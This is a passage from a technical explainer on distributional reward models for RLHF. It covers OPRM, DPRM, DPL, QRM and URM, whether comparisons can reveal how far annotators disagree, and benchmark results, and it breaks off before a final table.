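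Unlike categorical DPL, OPRM leaves ties out of the sum. In the opening example, the divisive completion wins with a probability of 64% and loses with a probability of 20%, and the 16% chance of a tie increases the loss whichever completion is labeled the winner. If OPRM put both completions entirely on the same rating, the loss would be infinite. Training therefore pushes OPRM to separate two completions even if annotators find them equally good, whereas DPL can predict 50% by giving them the same rating.

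### Why OPRM needs quality labels

Suppose training moves a small amount of probability $\epsilon$ from rating $k$ to rating $k+1$ for the chosen completion. The predicted probability of the correct pick rises by $\epsilon\, p_r(k)$, which is never negative, because the chosen completion now also beats the rejected one when the latter is rated $k$. Likewise, moving the rejected completion's probability to lower ratings never lowers the predicted probability of the correct pick. Each comparison therefore pushes the chosen completion towards 9 and the rejected one towards 1, and only conflicting comparisons counteract this.

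That works for ranking, but it distorts absolute quality, because the better of two terrible completions is still pushed towards a rating of 9. To anchor the scale, the researchers labelled completions "good" (ratings 7–9), "normal" (4–6) or "bad" (1–3).

The first version of the method counted only rating pairs inside the labelled ranges. When a good completion was compared with a bad one, the training target was the probability that the good one got at least a 7, multiplied by the probability that the bad one got at most a 3. This removed any incentive to raise the good completion's rating from 7 to 9. The final method, region flooding tuning, restores that incentive by expanding the permitted block of rating pairs into a triangle. Without the expansion, accuracy on one benchmark fell by 1.0% to 2.9%.

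An example in the paper shows the benefit of a fixed scale. One completion correctly calculates the area of a rectangle as 50, and another gets 250. A Bradley–Terry model scored them 0.03 and −2.70. These scores rank the completions correctly but don't show that the first answer is right. OPRM scored them 7.04 and 3.63, and adding quality labels moved the scores further apart, to 8.06 and 3.13.

### What the benchmarks measured

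The researchers trained OPRM on 130,000 examples, mostly from public preference datasets, using four sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. They tested it on four benchmarks that measure how often a reward model picks the better completion. Each cell below gives the accuracy in percent, first without quality labels and then with them.

| Parameters | Reward Bench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
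| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion | 87.8 → 86.2 | 61.1 → 62.3 | 61.3 → 62.4 | 71.5 → 70.1 | 70.4 → 70.3 |
| 14 billion | 89.3 → 87.3 | 63.0 → 63.4 | 64.3 → 65.6 | 73.8 → 72.8 | 72.6 → 72.3 |
| 32 billion | 91.3 → 88.9 | 63.9 → 64.6 | 66.1 → 67.3 | 75.6 → 74.8 | 74.2 → 73.9 |
| 72 billion | 89.3 → 89.1 | 65.1 → 65.3 | 64.3 → 66.4 | 73.5 → 74.2 | 73.1 → 73.8 |

The best average was 74.2%, compared with 71.3% for the strongest competitor, OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. But the competitors had different base models and training data. A more informative test kept the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and replaced the distributional loss with the Bradley–Terry loss. This lowered accuracy by 1.1% to 2.1%, so the distributional loss helped only modestly. On PPE Preference, which tests agreement with human votes, a Bradley–Terry model trained by DeepSeek scored 68.3%, higher than any version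 of OPRM.

At every size, quality labels raised both PPE scores and lowered the Reward Bench score. They also lowered the RMB score at all but the largest size. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* attributes the drops to noisy labels. GPT-4o assigned the labels, and people corrected them only where an answer could be checked, as in mathematics and coding.

That explanation fits the gains on PPE Correctness but not the losses on Reward Bench. Nearly all of those losses came from the benchmark's reasoning questions, which cover mathematics and code, where the labels should have been most reliable. At 32 billion parameters, reasoning accuracy fell from 96.7% to 88.4%, while accuracy on difficult chat questions rose slightly.

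RMB tests helpfulness and harmlessness separately. In the two smallest models, quality labels improved helpfulness accuracy slightly but cut harmlessness accuracy by 2.3 to 3.3 points. At 72 billion parameters, the pattern reversed. The averages don't show these changes, so anyone using such labels for safety would have to check the harmlessness results separately.

Better labels seemed to help. For role-playing conversations, six human experts assigned the labels, and the researchers kept a label only if at least two experts agreed. On a mix of role-play and general data, OPRM scored 70.2% with these labels and 68.1% without them. A Bradley–Terry model that used the same labels to give some comparisons more weight scored 67.9%.

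These accuracy figures all use the weighted average of the ratings, so they show that training with distributions can improve a single score, but they don't test the spread. The researchers also measured calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, after grouping the ratings into bad, normal and good. The average mismatch was 26.7% for the original Qwen model, 10.6% for OPRM and 5.2% with quality labels. But this test assumes that each completion has one correct quality level, which GPT-4o helped determine, so a model could do well on it without predicting how people's opinions differ.

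The researchers also consider a narrower kind of disagreement than hidden context can cause. In their main example, two annotators agree on which completion is better but disagree on how much better. In the college admissions example, by contrast, the two groups of students disagree about which completion is better. The researchers treated pairs whose quality labels contradicted the recorded preference as errors and removed them, although these made up less than 0.1% of the data.

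### Spread from latent variables or a simulated crowd

A reward model can also contain randomness without outputting a distribution directly. *VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) samples weights for objectives such as helpfulness, along with features of the completion, and computes a scalar reward from them. Repeated sampling could therefore produce a distribution of scores, but the paper evaluates only the reward model's accuracy and the policies trained with it.

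The Distributional Preference Reward Model (DPRM) takes its spread from a different kind of data. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling*, don't fit distributions to the results of comparisons. They start with a crowd's opinions of each completion and train the reward model to predict them. Each member of the crowd puts the completion into one of six categories, and each category has a fixed reward:

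| Category | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Helpful, harmless | 1 |
| Neutral, harmless | 0.5 |
| Not helpful, harmless | −1 |
| Helpful, harmful | −1 |
| Neutral, harmful | −1.5 |
| Not helpful, harmful | −3 |

The target is the share of people whose opinions fall in each category. When someone new gives an opinion, a running average updates the shares. The reward for training the policy is the mean of the predicted distribution, so 90% in the first category and 10% in the second gives a reward of 0.95.

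The training loss is the optimal transport distance between the predicted and target distributions. Moving probability from one category to another adds the amount moved times the difference in reward, and the distance is the smallest total that turns the prediction into the target. Suppose the target is the 90–10 split above. A prediction that puts the 10% in "not helpful, harmless" has a loss of 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15, and one that puts it in "not helpful, harmful" has a loss of 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is the same for both predictions because it depends only on the probabilities predicted for categories with nonzero probability in the target.

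However, the reward table gives both "not helpful, harmless" and "helpful, harmful" a reward of −1, so the training loss does not penalize moving probability between them. As a result, DPRM can confuse a useless refusal with a helpful but harmful answer.

Li and colleagues also simulated the crowd, by asking a commercial language model to estimate how a diverse population would categorise each of the 24,000 completions in 12,000 pairs from HH. The instructions conveyed the original human preference. For the rejected completion, they included the model's own estimate for the chosen one and a note that people had liked the rejected one less. The model then role-played characters such as a strict scientist, an impulsive teenager and an eccentric artist, whose opinions were used to update the estimate.

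The researchers trained several policies using a reward model of 1.3 billion parameters. On prompts from a dataset not used for training, human judges chose the best of five completions, each from a different version of Llama-2-7B. They picked the DPRM version 29.7% of the time and the Bradley–Terry version 17.0%. They picked a version whose reward model predicted the same crowd distributions but used cross-entropy 17.8% of the time, so predicting a distribution did not produce the gain by itself.

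DPRM also learned from the commercial model's detailed category judgements, which ordinary reward models trained on pairwise labels don't use, so it's hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from the distribution and how much from the richer data. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated opinions contain biases and propose collecting judgements from a real crowd.

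## Can comparisons reveal how far judgements really spread?

Two groups of people can hold different opinions and still produce the same comparisons, and no training method can then tell the groups apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues use such a case to prove that the ranking by expected utility can't always be recovered from comparisons alone (Theorem 3.4).

The proof needs only two completions and a hidden context with two equally likely values. Completion A always has a utility of 0, while B's utility depends on the context:

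| | B's utility in one context | B's utility in the other | B's mean | Comparisons that B wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First population | 3 | −1 | 1 | 50% |
| Second population | 1 | −3 | −1 | 50% |

B is better on average in the first population and worse in the second. A deterministic algorithm receives the same data from both, so it must rank A and B the same way in both and will be wrong in one. Collecting more comparisons can't fix this, because it only confirms the 50% figure.

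Comparisons also don't reveal the size of the disagreement, since B would still win half of them if its utility were 100 or −100. The same construction shows that win rates don't determine low quantiles, which the theorem doesn't cover. Suppose A is worth 0 and B is worth 1 in one context, while A is worth 5 and B is worth 4 in the other. Each wins half the time, and B is the cautious choice because its worst case is better. Swapping the two completions' utilities in both contexts makes A the cautious choice without changing the win rate.

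Annotators in this proof never make mistakes, so the strength of a preference has no effect on their choices. Real annotators are less consistent when a choice is close, so choice frequencies give some information about strength. Shirali and colleagues prove that this information still isn't enough if the labels are anonymous. Suppose 80% of annotators favour A by 0.5 points, the other 20% favour B by 4.6 points, and each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model. A wins about 50% of comparisons, although B is better by 0.52 points on average. If every preference is reversed, A is better by 0.52 points on average, but the win rate is still about 50%.

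Their Proposition 5.2 states that no M-estimator can consistently estimate, from anonymous labels, how much the utility gap between two completions varies across annotators. An M-estimator is a method that minimises an average loss over the data, as DPL does. Any spread that DPL outputs therefore depends on its assumptions as well as on the data.

### One annotator judges both completions

DPL predicts a comparison by drawing the two scores separately, as if a different person had rated each completion. In fact one annotator judges both, and someone who is generous to A may well be generous to B. If the two scores are normally distributed with correlation $\rho$, the probability that A wins is

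$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_a - m_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2 - 2\rho\, s_a s_b}}\right).$$

The denominator is the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores. DPL uses the same formula with $\rho$ set to zero, a simplification known as Case III of Thurstone's model. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also assumes independent scores.

The DPL paper doesn't calculate the size of this effect, but it is easy to work out from the formula. Suppose A's mean is 1 higher than B's and both true standard deviations are 1. The last column shows the standard deviation DPL would have to give each completion to match the true win rate, if it kept the gap between the means at 1.

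| True correlation | Comparisons that A wins | Standard deviation that DPL would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 99% | 0.32 |
| 0 | 76% | 1.00 |
| −0.9 | 70% | 1.38 |

The spread looks too small when the correlation is positive and too large when it is negative. Negative correlation is likely when annotators use conflicting criteria. On a dangerous request, someone judging helpfulness may rate a detailed answer highly and a refusal poorly, while someone judging harmlessness does the reverse. The exaggerated spread could still be a useful warning, even though it is inaccurate.

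The simplest failure occurs when half the annotators score everything three points higher than the other half but otherwise agree with them. Each completion's scores then have a standard deviation of 1.5. But the extra three points cancel out when an annotator compares two completions, so no comparison changes. The correlation between any two completions' scores is 1, and DPL would find no spread, even with unlimited data.

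This particular error is harmless for choosing between two answers to the same prompt. If every annotator prefers A to B, every quantile of A's true distribution is at least as high as the same quantile of B's. The error matters when developers use the spread to find contentious completions. If half the annotators think every available answer to a question about euthanasia is harmful, comparisons among those answers won't reveal that view.

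### Comparisons don't link the scores for different prompts

Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive number, leaves a Gaussian reward model's predictions the same. Fang and colleagues prove this for a constant and multiplier shared across a whole dataset. But annotators compare completions only with others for the same prompt, so each prompt can have its own constant and multiplier. For example, adding 5 to the mean reward of every answer to one cooking question changes none of the predicted comparisons.

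Real reward models have less freedom than this because the same weights score every prompt. But *ResponseRank* (2025), which presents a method for learning preference strength, notes that scores are meaningfully comparable only between items or features connected by similar training comparisons. If annotators compare poems only with poems and programs only with programs, how a poem's score compares with a program's depends largely on how the network happens to generalise.

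Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the best policy under the RLHF objective, since it shifts the score of every possible answer equally. Multiplying the scores does matter, because doubling them for one prompt has the same effect there as halving the KL penalty.

Both can distort $r^2$, the share of variance that DPL doesn't attribute to hidden context. Suppose the mean scores of each prompt's completions have a variance of 1, and the average variance within a completion's distribution is also 1. If every prompt has the same average score, $r^2$ is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. If the prompts' average scores have a variance of 8, $r^2$ is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, although the model predicts the same comparisons. A high $r^2$ could therefore come from arbitrary differences between prompts, even if annotators disagree a lot. Calculating $r^2$ separately for each prompt and then averaging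 would remove both distortions, but would require scoring several completions per prompt.

The categorical version of DPL has a related problem because its loss depends only on which level is higher, so the spacing between levels is arbitrary. A completion split evenly between the top two levels, 8/9 and 1, has a variance of about 0.003. Moving the top level from 1 to 10 would change no prediction but would raise that variance to about 21. Quantiles are more robust, because the 0.1-quantile stays on the same level whatever number is assigned to that level.

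### One label per pair rewards certainty

If a dataset has only one label for each pair, that label can't show whether annotators would disagree. Suppose ten annotators would have split 8–2, but the developers asked only one of them. A reward model would minimize its loss on that label by assigning a 100% probability to the response that annotator chose.

OPRM's training has the same effect because it pushes the two completions towards opposite ends of the rating scale. Its loss reaches zero when all the probability is on a rating of 9 for the chosen completion and a rating of 1 for the rejected one, which leaves no spread for either.

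Conflicting labels on similar pairs counteract this pressure, as long as the model generalises across those pairs rather than memorising each label. Memorisation could therefore affect comparisons of $r^2$ between datasets. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained their single-criterion models for two passes over the data and their mixed-criterion models for one, to keep the number of training steps roughly equal. The single-criterion models had more opportunity to memorise labels, which could have narrowed their distributions and raised their $r^2$.

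Collecting all ten labels means that overconfidence no longer lowers the model's loss. With an 8–2 split, the average loss is about 0.50 if the model gives A an 80% chance of winning and 0.93 if it gives A 99%. But many pairs of score distributions produce the same 80% prediction, so the labels don't show which completion people disagree about. A might always score 5 while B has an 80% chance of a 4 and a 20% chance of a 6. Or B might always score 5 while A has an 80% chance of a 6 and a 20% chance of a 4.

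### Asking the same person twice

Those ten labels also don't show whether the annotators have lasting differences of opinion. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly what anonymous labels leave open. They code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1 and define three quantities:

- $\mu$ is the average choice across the population.
- $\tau$ is the variance, across annotators, of each annotator's own average choice. It measures persistent disagreement.
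- $\alpha$ is the share of responses that would have been a tie, a refusal or an abstention if the interface had allowed it. The model assumes that people forced to choose in these cases flip a fair coin.

Anonymous labels determine only $\mu$. For any $\mu$, every combination with $\alpha \le 1 - |\mu|$ and $\tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2$ fits the data equally well. An 80–20 split gives $\mu = 0.6$, which allows explanations as different as these:

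| Explanation of the 80–20 split | $\tau$ | $\alpha$ | Chance that an annotator gives a different answer when asked again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone picks A four times out of five | 0 | 0 | 32% |
| 80% always pick A and 20% always pick B | 0.64 | 0 | 0% |
| 60% always pick A and 40% have no preference | 0.24 | 0.4 | 20% |

In all three cases, two different annotators disagree 32% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues prove that this rate minus the rate at which annotators disagree with themselves equals $\tau/2$, so one can find $\tau$ by asking each person the same question twice. Allowing people to abstain reveals $\alpha$. Developers need both $\tau$ and $\alpha$ to decide whether to treat a split as noise, personalise the answers or ask for more information.

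This takes a lot of data if developers want a guarantee for each pair. When $\tau$ and $\alpha$ are each 0.1 away from the decision threshold, the paper's bounds require about 61,000 single labels, 15,000 repeated pairs of labels and 1,000 labels with an abstain option to classify one pair correctly with 95% confidence. These bounds are conservative, and simulations worked with 512 single labels and at most 64 of each of the other two kinds. The model also assumes that an annotator's second answer is independent of the first, given that person's views. People who remember their first answer may repeat it, which would make random answers look like firm views.

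The proof of Theorem 3.4 also holds when comparisons are repeated, because its annotators are perfectly consistent. Both populations have $\tau = 1$, so asking again reveals nothing about how much they care. Repeats can reveal strength of preference when annotators are inconsistent. If someone follows the Bradley–Terry model, picking A 60% of the time implies a utility gap of about 0.4, and picking it 90% of the time implies about 2.2. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) discusses this use of repeats and warns that even a platform with many comparisons may find it hard to get repeated ones from any single user.

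Shirali and colleagues found a cheaper way to get similar information. They need to know only that the same person labelled two comparisons, which can be about different prompts. From many such pairs, they train a model to predict the chance that one annotator makes any two given choices. They can then ask that model about the same comparison twice, although no annotator answered it twice. If $J_1$ is the predicted chance of picking B both times and $J_2$ the chance of picking B and then A, the variance of the utility gap across annotators is approximately

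$$V = \frac{J_1 - (J_1 + J_2)^2}{\sigma'(\Delta)^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the average gap and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic function. The numerator is the variance of the annotators' individual probabilities of picking B, and the denominator converts it to the utility scale.

Suppose half the annotators pick B 80% of the time and half pick it 20% of the time. Then $J_1$ is 0.34, $J_2$ is 0.16 and the slope at a gap of zero is 0.25, so $V$ is 0.09/0.0625 = 1.44. The true variance is about 1.92. The estimate is too low because the formula approximates the logistic curve with a straight line.

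### Linking different comparisons by the same person

Knowing which comparisons came from the same person also helps to separate compromises from divisive completions. A proof in the appendix of the DPL paper gives an example. In one population, half the annotators rank three completions B, A, C and the other half rank them C, A, B. In another, half rank them A, B, C and half C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, but A is everyone's second choice in the first, while in the second it is the favourite of half the annotators and the last choice of the rest.

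If each annotator ranked all three completions, or if the dataset linked each person's comparisons, the two populations would be easy to tell apart, because an annotator who prefers A to B never prefers A to C in the first population and always does in the second. This fits a result that *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes to Qin and colleagues: pairwise preferences alone can't identify the hidden types of annotator, and rankings of at least three responses are necessary.

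The example also shows a limit of pairwise calibrated rewards, a 2025 method that trains several reward functions so that the share preferring each completion matches the share of annotators who prefer it. Each function scores both completions, so the method doesn't need DPL's independence assumption. But one set of reward functions could match the first population and another set the second, and both sets would fit the comparisons perfectly. Variational preference learning (Poddar and colleagues, 2024) instead uses information about individual users to learn personalised rewards.

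Developers who can get a label from every type of annotator can recover the average utility, even without repeated labels. Shirali and colleagues show that the comparisons on which every type agrees are enough to do this, if there are equally many annotators of each type and all follow the Bradley–Terry model. The odds of a unanimous vote for A rather than B then depend only on the sum of the types' utility gaps. In a test with simulated annotators who preferred long, short or medium-length text, a reward model trained on unanimous labels agreed with the true average reward in 93.9% of cases, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training. Because this method discards the disagreements, it doesn't measure the spread.

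### Strength of preference and absolute quality

Annotators can also say how much better one completion is than another. According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), Meta's Llama 3 team collected four grades, from "marginally better" to "significantly better", but treated the top two as the same and discarded the rest.

Whether graded labels reveal more about spread than binary ones depends on what the grades mean. Liu and colleagues propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the completion. Assuming that the average grade equals the true share of people who prefer it, they prove that graded and binary labels have the same expected loss, so both would lead to the same reward model with unlimited data. These grades help the reward model learn from fewer examples, but a large number of binary labels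 would reveal just as much about spread.

A grade that measures the annotator's own strength of preference is more informative. It could distinguish the populations in Theorem 3.4, since people who like B would call it much better in one population and slightly better in the other. This assumes that people mean the same thing by "much better". *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) measures strength of preference by how long people take to choose. In its linear model of preferences, response times allow a consistent estimate of the population's average preference, whereas estimates from choices alone remain biased.

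Even perfect measurements of strength concern only the difference between two completions, so they cannot detect the annotators who score everything three points higher. Detecting them requires judgements of one completion at a time. Fang and colleagues prove that two yes-or-no questions per completion are enough for a normal reward model. One asks whether the completion's quality reaches a low threshold, and the other whether it reaches a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of judgements pass the low threshold and 50% pass the high one, the mean and standard deviation are both 1. If only 69% pass the low threshold and 50% still pass the high one, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

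The calculation depends on assuming a normal distribution, because two percentages can't show whether a distribution has two peaks. It also requires the labels to vary as human judgements do. In their experiments, Fang and colleagues gave each completion a single score from another reward model or a language-model judge and compared that score with both thresholds, so the labels did not sample different people's opinions.

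The labels did improve accuracy. On the RewardBench benchmark, a model with 3 billion parameters trained on the MultiPref dataset scored 73.2% without them and between 78.4% and 82.1% with them, depending on where the labels came from. But the labels also added information from the external scorer about which answers are good, so the gain doesn't show that the estimated spread became more accurate.

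## How is a distribution learned from ratings?

Annotators rate one completion at a time on a fixed scale, so ratings keep information that comparisons discard. If half the annotators score everything three points higher than the other half, the ratings show it. Ratings also show how much better one completion is than another. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, point out that converting ratings into comparisons gives a pair rated 1 and 5 the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. Their scalar reward model, ArmoRM, learns from the ratings directly, and Dorka's QRM is a distributional version of it.

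ArmoRM predicts one number for each rated attribute by minimising the squared error. QRM minimises the pinball loss instead.

### The pinball loss

For a rating $y$, a prediction $q$ and a quantile level $\tau$ between 0 and 1, the pinball loss is

$$\rho_\tau(y,q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q. \end{cases}$$

At $\tau = 0.1$, the loss is 0.9 for a prediction one point too high and 0.1 for a prediction one point too low, so the best prediction is low enough that few ratings fall below it.

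The divisive completion from the opening example has two ratings of 1 and eight of 5. At $\tau = 0.1$, predicting 1 gives a loss of 0 for each 1 and 0.1 × 4 for each 5, a total of 3.2. Predicting 5 gives a loss of 0.9 × 4 for each 1 and 0 for each 5, a total of 7.2. Predicting the mean, 4.2, gives a total of 6.4. Of these three predictions, 1 has the lowest loss, and it is the 0.1-quantile. At $\tau = 0.5$, the total loss is 16 for predicting 1 and 4 for predicting 5, so the lower loss is at 5, the median.

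The same reasoning works for any set of ratings. Let $F(q)$ be the share of ratings at or below $q$. Raising the prediction slightly costs $1-\tau$ per point for each of those ratings and saves $\tau$ per point for each rating above $q$. The slope of the average loss is therefore

$$(1-\tau)\,F(q) - \tau\,\big(1-F(q)\big) = F(q) - \tau.$$

As the prediction $q$ increases, the loss falls while $F(q)$ is below $\tau$ and rises once $F(q)$ is above $\tau$, so the minimum is at the $\tau$-quantile. When $F(q)$ equals $\tau$ over an interval, every prediction in the interval minimizes the loss. For the ten ratings, this happens at $\tau = 0.2$, where any prediction from 1 to 5 gives a loss of 6.4.

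The slope depends on how many ratings lie on each side of the prediction, not on how far away they are. If the eight 5s became 50s, the mean would rise from 4.2 to 40.2, but the 0.1-quantile would still be 1.

Datasets rarely contain ten ratings of the same completion. Training on a single rating favors certainty, as training on a single comparison does, because the loss is lowest when every quantile equals the rating. A reward model learns a spread only because it has to make similar predictions for completions it represents similarly. Suppose it can't distinguish between 100 completions, of which 20 were rated 1 and 80 were rated 5. The loss is then lowest if it predicts the same quantiles for each of them as for the divisive completion. But raters may not disagree about any of the 100. The 20 could be programs with a bug that any programmer would spot but the reward model doesn't detect.

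### The Quantile Reward Model, step by step

Dorka built the first QRM on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, starting with weights from FsfairX, a scalar reward model that other researchers had trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. Dorka froze these weights and used this backbone only to turn a prompt and completion into a long list of numbers, called features. Because the weights never change, one pass over the data produces all the features that later training needs, which saves a lot of computation.

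The ratings cover 19 attributes from eight datasets, which Dorka lists by name:

- HelpSteer has five: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.
- UltraFeedback has an overall score plus instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.
- CodeUltraFeedback has five that concern programming answers, such as style and readability.
- BeaverTails has one, a label for whether the answer is safe.
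- Three other datasets have one general quality score each.

The eighth dataset adds mathematics examples to UltraFeedback's instruction-following attribute. Dorka rescaled every attribute to run from 0 to 1 and used at most 60,000 data points for each.

The first training step fits 361 linear quantile regressions: 19 per attribute, one for each level from 0.05 to 0.95. Each regression predicts its quantile as a weighted sum of the features, and training minimises the pinball loss plus a small penalty on large weights.

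Quantiles can even represent a yes-or-no label. If 80% of completions with certain features are safe, the ideal quantiles are 0 up to the 0.20 level and 1 above it. Fifteen of the 19 quantiles are then 1, so the average of all 19 is 0.79, close to the true mean of 0.8.

Dorka also copied ArmoRM's correction for length. Most attributes correlate strongly with verbosity, so a reward model could favour long answers. ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute's score, using a multiple large enough to remove the correlation on a reference dataset.

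The second step trains a gating network, a small neural network that sets how much each attribute counts. It takes only the prompt as input and outputs 19 nonnegative weights that add up to 1, so all completions for the same prompt get the same weights. Safety can get a large weight for a dangerous request and almost none for a mathematics problem.

The gating network learns from comparisons in ten datasets. Dorka computes the mean of each completion's combined distribution and puts the two means into the Bradley–Terry loss, leaving the quantile regressions fixed. The comparisons so affect the attribute weights only through the means, and training never checks the spread of the combined distribution against anyone's overall judgement.

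### Averaging quantiles is not mixing

QRM combines the attributes with a weighted average at each level:

$$Q_{\text{combined}}(\tau) = \sum_{m=1}^{19} g_m\, Q_m(\tau),$$

where $Q_m(\tau)$ is the $\tau$-quantile for attribute $m$ and $g_m$ is the attribute's weight. Dorka calls the result a mixture distribution, but this is a mistake. A mixture averages probabilities, so the share of the distribution at or below a score $r$ would be

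$$F_{\text{mixture}}(r) = \sum_{m=1}^{19} g_m\, F_m(r).$$

Suppose a completion is certain to get a 1 for helpfulness and a 0 for safety, and the two attributes have equal weights.

| | Chance of 0 | Chance of 0.5 | Chance of 1 | Variance | 0.1-quantile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averaged quantiles | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mixture | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |

When a response's helpfulness and safety scores conflict sharply, averaging them can put all the probability at 0.5. A bland answer that everybody rates 0.5 on both attributes gets the same distribution. The two methods always give the same mean, so the difference between them doesn't affect the gating network's training or the results of a benchmark that uses means. It matters only when someone uses the spread or a low quantile.

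Dorka presents QRM as able to represent conflicting preferences as separate modes, or peaks, in the distribution. It can do this when the ratings for a single attribute conflict. For example, if 20% of helpfulness ratings are 0 and 80% are 1, and safety is certainly 0.5, weighting the two attributes equally puts 20% of the distribution at 0.25 and 80% at 0.75, which preserves the two peaks. But QRM can't represent a conflict between attributes this way. This is a problem for safety, because a helpful answer to a harmful request puts helpfulness and safety in conflict.

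Suppose each annotator combines the attributes into a weighted total. The averaged quantiles give the true distribution of those totals if annotators who are strict about one attribute are equally strict about all the others. Otherwise, the distribution they give is too wide. For example, suppose half the annotators give helpfulness a 1 and safety a 0, and the other half do the opposite. With equal weights, every total is 0.5, but each attribute's ratings are split evenly between 0 and 1, so averaging the quantiles puts half the distribution at 0 and half at 1.

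A mixture fits a different situation, where each judgement uses one criterion and nobody recorded which. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe this kind of hidden context in HH. A developer could easily compute a mixture from QRM's outputs by pooling all 361 quantiles and giving each one its attribute's weight divided by 19. However, some attributes describe a completion without saying whether it is good. A short, simple and excellent answer has low complexity, so a mixture could give it a low peak despite its quality. Developers who mainly want a warning about harm may do better with the safety distribution alone, which QRM also provides.

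Newer quantile models are not necessarily designed to represent separate groups of raters. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains the policy on the median, which favours the divisive completion in the opening example. Part of its theoretical analysis assumes a distribution with one peak, which excludes completions that split raters into two groups.

### Quantiles that cross

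QRM fits each quantile separately, so the predicted 0.10-quantile can fall below the predicted 0.05-quantile. For example, with a single feature $h$, the fitted 0.05-quantile might be $0.20 + 0.30h$ and the fitted 0.10-quantile $0.30 + 0.10h$. At $h = 0.2$ they are 0.26 and 0.32, which is the right order, but at $h = 1$ they are 0.50 and 0.40. The model then predicts that 5% of ratings are below 0.50 and 10% are below 0.40, which is impossible.

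Any two straight lines that aren't parallel cross somewhere. With a good fit, they tend to cross far from most of the training data. Crossing can still be a problem in RLHF, because the policy may learn to write completions unlike any in the training data.

The simplest repair is to sort each attribute's quantiles before combining them. This restores the order but doesn't make the estimates more accurate. It also leaves the mean unchanged, so crossing is another problem that a benchmark based on means can't detect. Developers can instead fit the quantiles jointly. *Quantile Regression Neural Network* (Cannon, 2024) describes a software package that can fit several quantile functions that never cross.

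*Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026), which concerns models that score partial solutions to mathematics problems, criticises the pinball approach for treating each level independently and for requiring developers to choose the levels before training. For example, QRM has no output for the 0.01-quantile. Adding one would require fitting 19 more regressions, and with 60,000 ratings, only about 600 would lie below that quantile.

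### The RewardBench result from 2024

Dorka tested QRM on RewardBench, which the OPRM paper later used too. RewardBench includes pairs in which the worse completion has a subtle but checkable fault, such as a bug or a factual error. All three models below use the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and the figures are percentages.

| Model | Overall | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
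| Bradley–Terry backbone | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| ArmoRM | 90.8 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 |
| QRM | 91.2 | 97.2 | 78.5 | 91.1 | 98.0 |

The backbone averages 84.7 over the four categories shown. Its overall score isn't quite comparable with the other two because it includes a fifth category that they leave out. QRM improved on the backbone's four-category average by 6.5 points, but ArmoRM had already improved on it by 6.1 with the same kind of attributes and gating network and no distributions.

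The remaining 0.4 points are weak evidence for quantiles. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) lists 456 items in the benchmark's difficult chat category, so QRM's lead of 1.7 points there amounts to about eight items. Each category makes up a quarter of the overall score, so that lead adds 0.43 points, which is the entire gap. If the items are a random sample of possible questions, each model's overall score has a standard error of about 0.6 points. Some of that error cancels out because the two models answered the same items, but eight items are still little evidence. On safety, QRM scored 1.1 points lower than ArmoRM.

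QRM's training also differed from ArmoRM's in other ways, such as the gating network's learning rate, which was 0.0003 for QRM and 0.001 for ArmoRM. Dorka doesn't report how much QRM's score varies between training runs. Dorka suspects that QRM did better because it handles conflicting annotations better, but the experiment doesn't test this. Dorka also expects the main benefit to come from using the distribution in later training, which RewardBench doesn't measure.

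### A normal distribution for each attribute

In October 2024, Lou and colleagues proposed the Uncertainty-aware Reward Model (URM), which also predicts a distribution for each rated attribute. Its output layer gives the mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ of a normal distribution for each of five attributes from HelpSteer2, the successor to HelpSteer. URM needs only two outputs per attribute, and the quantiles of a normal distribution never cross. But like the normal version of DPL, it can't represent two camps of raters.

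Lou and colleagues tried two ways of training it. The first is maximum likelihood, which makes the observed ratings as probable as possible. Apart from a constant, the loss for a rating $y$ is

$$\log s + \frac{(y-m)^2}{2s^2}.$$

The first term penalises a wide distribution, and the second penalises a narrow one that misses the rating. For the ten ratings, the loss is lowest at a mean of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 1.6, which are the correct values.

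The other way is to draw a random score from the predicted distribution and penalise its squared distance from the rating. The average penalty is

$$(y-m)^2 + s^2,$$

which is always lowest at $s = 0$. Raters could disagree completely and this loss would still push the spread towards zero. Lou and colleagues prove that every training step shrinks it, and they report that it fell to around 0.01 in practice.

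They compared both versions with a model that predicts one number per attribute, using two different backbones. These are overall RewardBench scores:

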